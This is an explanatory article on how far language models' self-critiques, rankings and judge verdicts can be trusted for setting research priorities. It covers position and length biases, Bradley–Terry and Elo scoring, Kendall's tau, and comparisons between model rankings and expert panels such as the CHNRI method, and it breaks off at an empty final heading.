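# How reliable language models are at critiquing their own answers and ranking research priorities

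## What it means to use a model's self-assessment as evidence

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce text, and people have begun to use them to help decide which research to do. A person asks a model which of several research questions most deserves money or effort, then asks it to find and correct faults in its answer. The person may then put the same question to other models and, if the answers match, cite the agreement as support. This practice combines self-ranking, in which a model orders options by its own judgement (sometimes options it proposed itself), with self-critique, in which a model examines its own answer for faults. Convergence means that different models give the same or similar answers.

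### An invented exercise

Suppose an author is writing about AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. She picks five research directions: interpretability (working out from a model's internal computations why it behaves as it does), scalable oversight (using AI help to check AI work that people cannot check unaided), control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it worked against its operators), dangerous-capability evaluations (testing whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a weapon) and multi-agent safety (preventing failures that arise when many AI systems interact). She asks three models from different companies to rank the five by importance, then tells each one to criticise and revise its list.

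| | First list | List after self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | oversight, interpretability, control, evaluations, multi-agent | oversight, control, interpretability, evaluations, multi-agent |
| Model B | interpretability, oversight, evaluations, control, multi-agent | oversight, interpretability, evaluations, control, multi-agent |
| Model C | oversight, evaluations, interpretability, control, multi-agent | no change |

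Her article reports that three leading models, each after criticising its own work, put scalable oversight first.

The procedure has four steps (elicit, critique, revise, compare), and the article relies on a different assumption at each. An elicited list shows how a model orders the options only if the order comes from their content, not from their sequence in the prompt or the randomness with which models usually pick words. The critique has to name real faults. If Model B objected, for example, that interpretability has been slow to give developers tools they use, the objection might be sound, or it might only be a plausible sentence of the kind the instruction asked for. The revision has to improve the list, but the table shows only that two of the lists changed.

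The three models' agreement is evidence only if it makes their shared answer more likely to be true. Chance is easier to dismiss as an explanation than a shared flaw. If each model picked its top direction independently and at random from the five, all three would agree in 5 × (1/5)³ of cases, or one in 25. *Research agenda interpretive debate*, a proposal for studying model behaviour, argues that when different methods, such as prompting a model and retraining it, lead to the same verdict, a flaw peculiar to one method cannot explain the result. But the three models all received the same prompt, so a flaw in it would have reached all of them.

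People already use language models to rank work and estimate risks. Health research funders have long had experts and practitioners score candidate questions in formal exercises, and *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises* (Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan, 2025) considers ChatGPT as a fast and cheap complement to them. Some automated research systems rank their own output. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), language models carried out the research, and a model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares texts, ranked the finished reports. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes using a language model to play panels of five experts who estimate risks. Writers on AI safety and charity use models more informally. *Most impactful posts on Effective Altruism Forum from 13th* uses estimates from Claude Opus 4.5 to rank a month of forum posts by expected benefit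 per character of text.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which a method gives the same result when repeated under conditions that should not matter, such as on another day or with the options in another order. Validity is the extent to which the result measures what the user wants to measure, which here is the real value of a research direction. Testing validity requires ground truth, an outside standard for checking whether a judgement is right. Some researchers do not separate the two terms. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats accuracy as one component of a judge's reliability, so a reader who sees "reliable" in a paper on model judges should check which property the experiment tested.

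Suppose the author repeats her exercise a hundred times, and each of the three models returns the same revised list every time, with multi-agent safety last. Their rankings would be perfectly reliable, in the sense of being consistent. Suppose too that fifteen years later the worst accidents come from trading and logistics agents interacting in ways nobody had studied, while the oversight research has mostly duplicated work that companies did anyway. In that case, all three hundred lists were wrong to put multi-agent safety last.

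A small equation shows why repetition could not help her. Write the score that a model gives a direction as

x = v + b + e

where v is the direction's true value, b is an error that recurs whenever the question goes to the model, and e is an error that varies from run to run and averages out to zero. The mean of many runs approaches v + b. Repetition gets rid of e and leaves b untouched, and if several models share the same b, then averaging over the models leaves it too.

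Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models, five times at each of their reasoning settings, how probable it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between models and settings rather than between runs, was 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the mean of five. Averaging made the measurement much more consistent, but that doesn't show whether the answers are close to the true probability, which nobody knows.

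Where a standard does exist, researchers have found that a model's judgments can be reliable without being valid. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested model judges that had to choose the better of two answers. One of its measures was test–retest reliability, a judge's agreement with itself when it evaluates the same items again. A judge that always chose whichever answer came first would score perfectly on this measure, but its verdicts would carry no information about the answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder form of this fault, although both had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, which should split the verdicts evenly between the two positions, but Qwen's split was off by 19.2 percentage points and Gemini's by 12.5. Most of the 21 judges did far better, so a model should be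 tested for this fault rather than assumed to have it.

A judge can also be steady because it misses changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on texts with small edits, some to the substance of a claim and some only to its style. A good judge should respond only to the edits of substance. Seven judges with similar steadiness scored 0.945 for ignoring style edits and 0.319 for responding to substantive ones. They largely missed edits that made a claim stronger. Changing "may reduce this risk" to "will remove it" in a research proposal would be such an edit, and a reviewer would want a judge to catch it.

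A more capable model does not necessarily fix a lack of validity either, because the fault may lie in the question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that set out to count the falsehoods asserted by AI agents working in teams. Its judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the original scoring method. The invented exercise runs a similar risk if its author asks which direction is most important when she wants to know where the next grant should go.

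### Three things the output might be evidence of

If her result holds up on repetition, it is good evidence of what these models tend to say in reply to her prompt. Some readers will want to know that, such as those who expect AI systems to advise funders.

A model's self-assessment is weaker evidence of what is in the literature it was trained on. Garry and colleagues treat ChatGPT's rankings as a distillation of the texts on the internet about a topic. This approach counts all of those texts as expert and leaves out people who have published nothing online, however much they know. In AI safety, the texts include ready-made lists of priorities, such as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A model that learned from it could return its headings without weighing them against each other.

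*The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), a forum post from May 2026, describes a test similar to the invented exercise. It asked ten configurations of seven models where they would give money if they had some, and eight put global health first. The post's explanation is that ideas from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving and working that do the most good, have become a sort of common sense. One commenter replied that hardly anyone discusses where to give without already having a cause in mind, and that those who do are mostly in or near that movement, so the models may just be returning the most common answer to an unusual question. If the commenter is right, the eight matching answers are evidence of who writes about the question.

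Models can also give a distorted picture of the literature. In Kauk's data, the middle 90% of models gave a risk between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' median of 10.0% lies between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%, so someone who treated the models' answers as a summary of expert opinion would get a reasonable central figure but would not see how much the experts disagree. Kauk thinks the models' position is unlikely to be an independent judgement, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

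The author's readers want to know which research is valuable. Her ranking is evidence of that only if the models reflect the literature faithfully and the literature is right. Even then, its value as evidence comes from the experts who wrote the texts. Models might do more than repeat what they have read, and Kauk reports a pattern that leaves this possibility open. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, stated higher risks, about 13.2% at the top of the price range against 7.0% at the bottom, and a plain average of human writing would not obviously produce that trend. He treats it only as an association. It shows that the answer varies with the model, but not whether the more expensive models are closer to the truth.

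### What could show a ranking to be wrong

People can check a proof or a sum regardless of what it is for. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sorts fields by how people evaluate the work in them. Some fields have a clear number to improve. In what he calls normal science, experiments and formal methods constrain the argument. In conceptual research, people think, argue and form a view without ever seeing the answer. He counts choosing between research projects as conceptual work, which he thinks humans have a poor record of evaluating.

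Work on a chosen problem can be much easier to evaluate than the choice of problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had automated researchers devise training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, that public benchmarks already measure. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The benchmarks were enough to compare the methods, but not to determine whether these ten problems deserved the effort more than some other ten.

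One reason is that value depends on goals. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), experts picked the ten most important priorities and, separately, the ten most cost-effective, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The same panel can therefore produce two different lists without contradicting itself. Goals also depend on what people fear. Among the researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the most common disaster scenario was a takeover by AI systems with the wrong aims, but some emphasized instability, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human power, and control research is presumably worth less to them.

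The value of funding a research direction also depends on what others already fund. A direction that deserves a tenth of the field's money may deserve none of the next grant if it already receives a fifth. The results also take a long time to appear. *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, a list of open problems from Anthropic's alignment researchers, starts from the premise that AI will have radically changed the world by the time the work matters. Even then, nobody will see what the unfunded directions would have produced.

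That leaves two possible standards, expert judgement and later results, and the option of using neither. Expert judgement is available now, and Garry and colleagues propose to use it. The model would rank topics on which experts have already published a ranking, using only earlier evidence so that it could not copy, and its ranking would be compared with theirs. But experts disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science*, the model judge agreed with an individual expert more often than two experts agreed with each other, which suggests that the judge is good but also that expert judgement is a weaker standard. The organiser of a survey of leading figures, commenting on *Survey of AI safety*, had the impression that they hold "a wide range of views". Comparing the model with experts also cannot reveal an error that the experts share.

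Checking a ranking against later results comes closer to measuring what a funder wants to know. *Ideometrics* (Rudan and Sheikh, 2025), which maps more than 70 methods for generating and ranking ideas, bases its claim to be founding a science partly on this test, since a ranking implies predictions about how competing ideas will perform. Citation counts usually stand in for those results. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) objects that citations reflect the visibility of authors and the prestige of journals more than the quality of research. Citations also take years to accumulate, and by then the papers may be in the training text of the models being tested.

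The remaining option is to report only how the models behave, without judging their answers against a standard, as Trehan and Chopra did. They built 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 machine-learning papers, each pairing a step that the paper's authors recommended with a plausible one from a similar paper, and showed every pair to eight models in both orders. Depending on the model, the choice changed with the order in 12.5% to 28.7% of pairs. These changes are failures of reliability that can be counted without knowing which step was better. In another 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, the model preferred the step that the paper's authors had not recommended, in both orders. The models may have been wrong in those cases, or they may have seen something the paper's authors missed, and the experiment cannot show which.

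## How a model's answers become a ranking

Trehan and Chopra showed their models two options at a time, while the author in the invented exercise asked for all five in one list. A third method is to have the model score each option separately and then sort the scores. The same model can rank the same options differently depending on the method, so it helps to know which one produced a ranking.

### Lists, scores and comparisons

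Asking a model directly for an ordered list takes a single request. The user names the options, or lets the model propose them, and asks for them in order of importance. The list doesn't show how much more important one option is than the next, so first and second place may be almost level or far apart.

Scores against a rubric, a written set of criteria, show how far apart answers are as well as their order. For research ideas, *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) uses novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness. Someone then has to combine the scores, and the method affects the result. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a model judge score pairs of research proposals on five criteria and compared the scores with separate overall verdicts. The sum of all five scores gave the same winner as the overall verdict in 145 of 180 cases, and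 the sum of only three gave the same winner in 170.

In a pairwise comparison, the model picks the better of two options. *Distill, Debate, Discover* judges ideas this way because earlier studies suggest that model judges come closer to human judgement when they compare options than when they score them. Comparing every pair can take many requests, since n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five options and 190 for twenty. A forced choice can also exaggerate a difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes cases in which a judge's pairwise verdicts look decisive although its separate scores for the two options hardly differ.

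### From verdicts to strengths

The usual way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a positive number s, its strength, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Suppose a judge compares each pair of three research directions 30 times. Oversight beats interpretability 20 to 10, interpretability beats control 20 to 10, and oversight beats control 24 to 6. Odds of 20 to 10 mean that oversight is twice as strong as interpretability, and interpretability is twice as strong as control. Only the ratios matter, so we can set control's strength to 1, which gives interpretability 2 and oversight 4. With these strengths, oversight should beat control in 4/5 of comparisons, or 24 of 30, which matches the observed result.

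Real verdicts rarely fit this well. If control had instead beaten oversight 20 to 10, the three directions would form a cycle with 30 wins each, and the model would give them equal strengths. Someone who saw only the strengths would mistake a judge with contradictory preferences for an indifferent one. Model judges do have such circular preferences, according to research cited in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026).

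Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same strengths on another scale:

R = 400 × log₁₀(s) + a constant

Doubling an option's strength adds about 120 points to its rating. If the average rating is 1,200, the three directions would be rated about 1,320, 1,200 and 1,080. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of this kind from more than 6,000 comparisons in which computer scientists judged research ideas written by AI systems. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 1,099.5 on its own and 1,276.5 inside a research program called AI-Researcher. With a gap of 177 points, the higher-rated system should win about 73% of comparisons between the two.

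Some tournaments update Elo ratings after every match instead of fitting all the verdicts at once, so the order of the matches affects the final ratings. For example, if two options start at 1,200 and each wins one of two matches against the other, with at most 32 points at stake per match, the winner of the second match finishes about three points ahead.

### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same n options agree:

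tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. In the invented exercise, the first lists of Models A and B disagree on the order of two pairs (oversight and interpretability, and control and evaluations) and agree on the other eight, so their tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Two random orderings of five options reach 0.6 or more about 12% of the time, so a value like this from one pair of short lists is weak evidence of shared judgement.

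The author's article emphasized that all three models put oversight first after criticising their own answers. But the average tau over the three pairs of models is 0.6 for both the first and the revised lists, because the models came to agree about first place but agreed less about the lower ranks.

Two judges' rankings can also agree much more closely than their verdicts on individual matches. *Before the Action* (2026) used tau, among other measures, to compare two model judges' rankings of 16 entries in each of several domains. The rankings were essentially the same, but the judges agreed on only 63% to 68% of individual matches. Disagreements over single matches largely cancel out when every entry is in many matches. A ranking of five research directions is based on only ten pairs, which leaves much less room for disagreements to cancel out.

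### What moves a ranking when the options stay the same

The order in which two answers are presented is the best-known influence on a model's verdict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the answers in each pair and measured the share of verdicts that changed. To separate bias from randomness, they subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. After this correction, the swap changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026.

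Position bias is therefore a smaller problem in many current models than older warnings suggest, but some recent models still show it strongly. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the later text in 794 of the 908 comparisons that the analysis classed as biased, and the earlier text in one. Research priorities are also hard to rank because the entries on a good shortlist tend to be nearly equal, and earlier work cited in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that position bias is strongest in such cases.

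To correct for the effect of order, the user can ask about each pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict if it stays the same and recording a tie otherwise, while some researchers count a verdict that changes as wrong. Verdicts that changed were about as accurate as a coin toss in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), which is a good reason to discard them. Its four judges matched the reference answers on 60% to 69% of the pairs where order made no difference, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did. *DIAL* (2026) describes another option, which is to add a term for display order to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate the advantage of coming first. When the model ranks a whole list directly, the user can shuffle the options before each run.

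Swapping the order of two answers can't reveal a preference if the judge has none. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a Gemma model picked the first answer in about 88% of its choices. A judge that picks the first answer with probability q, regardless of content, contradicts itself after a swap with probability q² + (1 − q)², or 79% when q is 0.88. A judge with a real but noisy preference, which picks its favourite with probability p, contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A contradiction rate above 50% therefore shows that the judge is following position, but a lower rate could come from either position bias or noise.

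Wording matters in both the question and the descriptions of the options. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Changing the layout of the same prompt changed about 5% of their verdicts. Tone had a much larger effect. A typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer was written in an emotional tone, and ordinary model judges from 2026 were also susceptible. Rewriting the answers may have made some of them less clear, so tone may not be the whole explanation.

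A user can reduce wording effects by asking the question in several equivalent ways, averaging the results, and describing every option in the same format. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that a common format helps. Their proposals all had the same six fields, and when they reworded one field without harming its content, the judge returned a tie in all 120 comparisons.

The effect of length on judges' scores has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave padded answers higher scores, but all five of the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment gave a good answer a lower score when it was padded, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, from June 2026, still warns that judges prefer longer text and recommends telling them to penalise unnecessary length. With a current judge, that instruction could make the bias worse. It is safer to write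 all the descriptions to the same length, or to add the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model and compare the options as if they were equally long.

That leaves sampling noise, the variation between runs of an identical prompt. On open-ended questions, the 2026 judges repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts. Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but slowly when the verdicts are close to evenly split. If a judge picks one option in 60% of runs, a majority of five runs will pick that option 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 runs will do so 85% of the time. Repeating one prompt also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that uncertainty about neighbouring places on a leaderboard came almost entirely from the selection of test prompts rather than from the judge's inconsistency. Someone ranking research directions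 may therefore learn more from running ten wordings of a prompt once each than from running one wording ten times.

All these repairs reduce e, the part of the error in x = v + b + e that averages out. Reducing it can bring a ranking somewhat closer to the truth, because noise obscures the judge's correct assessments, but the recurring error b limits the gain. Lukassen and colleagues averaged each decision model's probabilities over both orders, which removes position bias by construction. Accuracy changed by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points.

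A bias can make a model's judgments look valid. The typical decision model marked down any answer with an invented citation. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the citation, and fell to 41% when the better one did.

### Five tools, four diseases

Most people who ask a model for priorities ask it to list them directly. In *Exploring variation in research priorities generated by AI tools*, Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2026) examined how much such a list depends on the tool. On 9 July 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Perplexity, all at default settings, to list in order of importance the 20 greatest research priorities for improving treatment of each of four diseases (cancer, COVID-19, HIV and Alzheimer's). They asked each tool once per disease, which produced 20 lists and 400 priorities.

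Different tools word the same priority differently, so the researchers matched priorities by meaning. A language model turned each priority into a vector, a long row of numbers that represents its content. Cosine similarity then measures how nearly two vectors a and b point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. For each of the top ten priorities on one tool's list, the researchers took the closest match among all 20 on another tool's list. They did this for every pair of tools, in both directions, which gave 800 matches.

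| Tool | Average similarity of matches involving it, minus the average of all other matches |
|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.027 |
| Claude | +0.016 |
| ChatGPT | +0.012 (not statistically significant) |
| Perplexity | −0.024 |
| DeepSeek | −0.032 |

DeepSeek and Perplexity differed most from each other. For Alzheimer's disease, DeepSeek's priorities included gene editing and drugs against the tau protein, neither of which had a close counterpart on Perplexity's list. Perplexity's priorities with no close counterpart on DeepSeek's list included support for caregivers and better delivery of care, but also research into disease mechanisms.

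On 31 July the researchers gave these two tools the original prompt again, and also a reworded one that asked the tool to imagine being a researcher on the treatment of disease. In every round DeepSeek's answers leaned towards technical medicine and Perplexity's towards public health. This is the study's best-supported result. A funder who consulted only DeepSeek would get a different agenda from one who consulted only Perplexity, and neither would discover the difference by repeating the question.

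Gemini's place at the top is less secure. The researchers did not rerun Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT, so Gemini's position is based on one list per disease. Gemini's 80 matches per disease all reuse that list, so they are less informative than 80 independent observations.

The measure also takes little account of rank. If one tool returned another's list in reverse order, each of the top ten priorities would still have a perfect match among the other tool's 20. Differences in writing style may also affect the measure, since DeepSeek wrote clipped notes full of drug and gene names and Perplexity wrote general sentences.

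Garry and colleagues conclude in their abstract that Gemini "performs well" for researchers who want to use a single tool, but they state in the body of the paper that they are not evaluating whether the priorities are good, accurate or valuable. Inferring good performance from similarity requires assuming that priorities shared by several tools are better than those named by only one, and the paper does not test this assumption.

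A weaker version of the advice is defensible, because a funder who can use only one tool and cannot check its answer may reasonably want to avoid an eccentric list. But the paper's measure only shows which of the five tools is most typical. A tool that repeated the commonplaces of the literature would score well whether or not they were right, and a tool that found a neglected treatment would lose points for it. The paper also recommends adding DeepSeek and Perplexity for breadth, which treats being different from the other tools as an advantage.

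### Tournaments of ideas

Some automated research systems rank their own ideas by tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which several programs, all running on Gemini 2.0, propose, review and rank scientific hypotheses. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200. The ranking program tends to match similar hypotheses against each other and gives priority to new and highly rated ones. It decides matches between the leading hypotheses through a simulated scientific debate over several turns, and other matches through a single comparison. Another program writes new hypotheses based on the winners, and these also enter the tournament.

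Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system kept computing. Gemini both wrote and judged the hypotheses, so the ratings could have risen because the hypotheses improved or because they came to match what Gemini rates highly. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

Higher-rated answers were more often correct on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. The top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the tournament can pick out the correct answer to a question that has one, but much weaker evidence that it can pick out the hypothesis most worth testing.

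The evidence is weaker for open research goals. Experts ranked the output of four systems on 11 goals and put Co-Scientist first, with an average rank of 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5. In one laboratory study, experts chose five drugs from the 30 top-rated candidates for treating a form of leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. Nobody tested low-rated candidates, so the experiment cannot show whether the ratings separated good candidates from bad ones. The ranking did better in one microbiology case, where the top-ranked hypothesis about how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria matched a discovery the researchers had not yet published.

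*What Proves You Wrong* presents Lit2Test, a more tightly controlled tournament that ranks models by the research proposals they write. Wang and colleagues assembled 200 "neighbourhoods", sets of four machine-learning papers that together leave a question open. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote one proposal per neighbourhood. Each proposal had to specify a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, a minimal test, a decisive measurement, and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis.

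Four proposals form six pairs, so there were 1,200 comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each one in both orders without being told which model wrote each proposal. In 950 comparisons it chose the same proposal both times. In the other 250 its choice changed or it declared at least one tie. It judged each order only once, with random sampling, so some of these 250 may reflect random variation rather than the order of the proposals.

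GPT-5.2 ranked first on the 950 stable verdicts, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. To test how much this order depended on the particular comparisons, Wang and colleagues used a bootstrap, drawing 1,200 comparisons at random from the original 1,200, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the ranking. They did this 10,000 times and got the same order every time. The order also never changed when they resampled whole neighbourhoods, which allows for the six pairs in each neighbourhood sharing the same papers and proposals.

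The 10,000 rankings come from resampling the same data, so they add no new evidence. They all agree because the margins are wide. The narrowest result between neighbours in the ranking was GLM-5's 93 to 46 win over DeepSeek-V3.2, with 61 cases unsettled. That lead is about four standard errors from a draw, so resampling would hardly ever reverse it. A stable bootstrap ranking therefore shows that the order does not depend on which comparisons happened to be in the sample, provided that the judge, the instructions and the kind of paper stay the same. If Gemini's judgments consistently favoured GPT-5.2's style, all 10,000 rankings would include that bias.

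Other checks in the study address what the bootstrap leaves out. When the researchers awarded all 250 unsettled cases to the lower-ranked model, first and second place swapped, as did third and fourth, but the top two stayed above the bottom two. A second judge, from a different company, produced the same order. Three computer science undergraduates who judged a sample also separated the top two from the bottom two, although they agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.238, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

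The most direct evidence of validity comes from comparing intact proposals with deliberately damaged copies. When the researchers spoiled one field of a proposal in an obvious way, the judge, Gemini, chose the intact version in all 120 comparisons. With subtler damage it still favoured the intact version, though less consistently. Gemini was therefore responding to the quality of the proposed test, which the benchmark is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues do not claim that a testable proposal will succeed, and they did not ask the judge whether the question was worth answering.

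Each model in Lit2Test took part in 600 comparisons across 200 sets of papers. The author with five research directions has only ten pairs and no larger population to sample from. She could rerun her prompt a thousand times and bootstrap the results, but the confidence intervals would show only how much the results vary between runs. To find out how much the ranking depends on her descriptions, her criteria or her choice of judge, she would have to vary those too.

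## Model rankings compared with expert panels

Rerunning or rewording a prompt tests how stable a model's ranking is, but not whether experts in the field would rank the options the same way. To test that, a funder needs an expert ranking produced by a known procedure. Health research has many such rankings, and the most widely used procedure there is the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method.

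### From expert opinions to a priority score

Igor Rudan led the development of the CHNRI method. In *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, Rudan (2025) lists the difficulties it had to overcome: possible research ideas are endless, nobody knows in advance which will succeed, and people whose preferred ideas rank low must still accept the result.

The organisers first set the context, such as the region, the population and when they expect results, and choose a few criteria. The five standard criteria are whether research could answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment or measure, whether people could deliver and afford it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would make health fairer. Dozens of experts then propose a few ideas each, and the organisers merge the duplicates, which typically leaves 100 to 200 ideas.

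Next the experts mark every idea against every criterion. They give 1 if the idea is likely to meet the criterion, 0 if it is unlikely to, and 0.5 if they know the subject but can't decide. They leave a blank if they don't know enough to judge. The organisers average each idea's marks on each criterion, ignoring blanks. The mean of these averages is the idea's research priority score.

Song, Adeloye and colleagues (2024), in *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, had 42 members of the International Society of Global Health score 163 ideas in this way, with slightly different criteria. The idea in third place was to find ways of making disease surveillance faster and more accurate. It scored 0.902 for feasibility, 0.905 for reducing the harm of a pandemic, 0.774 for the chance of a paradigm shift, 0.888 for practical use and 0.700 for equity. (An equity score of 0.700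 is what 28 points from 40 answers would give.) Its research priority score is therefore

(0.902 + 0.905 + 0.774 + 0.888 + 0.700) / 5 = 0.834

Two ideas scored higher than surveillance: scaling up the production of vaccines and medicines in low- and middle-income countries (0.860), and improving the support that international organisations give those countries (0.838). They ranked higher because of their equity scores, which were 0.923 and 0.951. Without that criterion, surveillance would have averaged 0.87, ahead of vaccine production at 0.84 and international support at 0.81. A panel's ranking, like a model's, depends on the criteria chosen beforehand.

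Rudan says the scores measure the experts' "collective optimism" about each idea. The order near the top is uncertain. In the pandemic exercise, the 95% confidence intervals for the first idea (0.805 to 0.900) and the tenth (0.743 to 0.850) overlap.

The experts also disagreed with each other a good deal. Song and colleagues measured agreement on each idea as exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the experts' marks of 0, 0.5 or 1. The measure equals 1 when everyone gives the same mark, 1/2 when the panel splits evenly between two marks, and 1/3 when it splits evenly among all three. The median over the 163 ideas was 0.476, so the marks on a typical idea were about as scattered as an even split between two marks. Agreement was higher for the top ideas, partly because an idea can only average close to 1 if nearly everyone gives it a 1.

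According to Rudan, the rankings become very stable with 45 to 55 scorers, which makes them reliable but not necessarily valid.

### Two panels and four chatbots

On 28 July 2023, Song and colleagues asked ChatGPT (version 3.5) to list the greatest research priorities in pandemic preparedness in order of importance. It returned 14 headings, and the researchers looked for corresponding ideas from the experts. The table lists nine of the headings.

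| ChatGPT's heading | ChatGPT's rank | Ranks of the matching expert ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine development and faster approval | 1 | 1 |
| Antiviral drugs | 2 | 1 |
| Surveillance and early detection | 3 | 3 |
| Links between human, animal and environmental health | 5 | 20 |
| Behavioural and social sciences | 6 | 13, 15 |
| Global coordination and governance | 8 | 2 |
| Medical supply chains | 9 | 4, 8, 14, 19 |
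| Vulnerable populations | 10 | 6, 9, 11, 12, 16 |
| Economic and social impact | 14 | none in the top 20 |

The headings are broad enough to match easily, which makes the similarities less striking than Song and colleagues found them. Both lists put vaccines first, but ChatGPT's entry is mainly about inventing vaccines and speeding up their approval, while the experts' is about getting them made in poorer countries. A funder would pay different people for each. The researchers filed the experts' 13th idea, an index of how well prepared countries are, under behavioural science. Broad headings can also match ideas that the experts rejected as less important. ChatGPT's 12th priority, innovative technologies, covers AI and telemedicine, so it would include one such idea, chatbots for primary care.

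*WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine* (Ahn, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with newer models. The World Health Organization coordinated an exercise in which 34 specialists scored 157 ideas about treatments such as herbal medicine and acupuncture. On 25 March 2025, the researchers gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Grok 3 a single prompt asking for the ten most important research priorities in the field. These are the top five on each list, shortened.

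| | Experts | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traditional medicines for blood sugar and diabetes | Evidence of safety and efficacy | Efficacy and safety | Standard research methods |
| 2 | Herb–drug interactions in older patients | Integration into primary care | Mechanisms | Research capacity and training |
| 3 | Traditional exercise to prevent frailty | Regulation and quality | Global health integration | More research funding |
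| 4 | Traditional medicines for cholesterol and triglycerides | Mechanisms and translation | Patient-centred outcomes | Effectiveness and safety |
| 5 | Integrative care for metabolic syndrome | Non-communicable diseases | Pharmacology and botany | Efficacy for specific conditions |

The experts listed topics specific enough to design a study around, while the models listed general research areas. Ahn and colleagues consider efficacy and safety, chronic disease, mental health and integration into health systems to be priorities shared by the experts and the models. None of the models explicitly listed exercise for frailty, which the experts ranked third.

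According to the paper's abstract, all three models emphasised research capacity, policy and health systems. Grok 3's list fits this description best, with capacity second, funding third and policy sixth, and the results section presents that emphasis as unique to Grok. ChatGPT-4o also ranked regulation and primary care highly. Some of these entries, such as a campaign for more funding, are not research questions.

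Each of the four models wrote its own short list instead of scoring the experts' ideas. The researchers then compared themes without stating a rule for what counts as a match. They also did not repeat the prompt, although Garry and colleagues' comparison of five tools shows how much such a list can depend on the tool. A stricter test would give a model all 157 ideas in shuffled order, have it score them on the same five criteria, and calculate Kendall's tau between its ranking and the panel's.

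A result from that test would mean little without knowing how well one group of experts predicts another. Ahn and colleagues' data give a rough idea. Half of their scorers came from high-income countries and half from low- and middle-income countries, and the two halves' top-ten lists share only four ideas. Random lists would share fewer than one on average, so the experts agreed to some extent. By that standard, a model whose top ten shared five ideas with the whole panel's would be doing rather well. Each half had only 17 scorers, so some of the difference between them may be noise.

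### Verdicts on the same ideas

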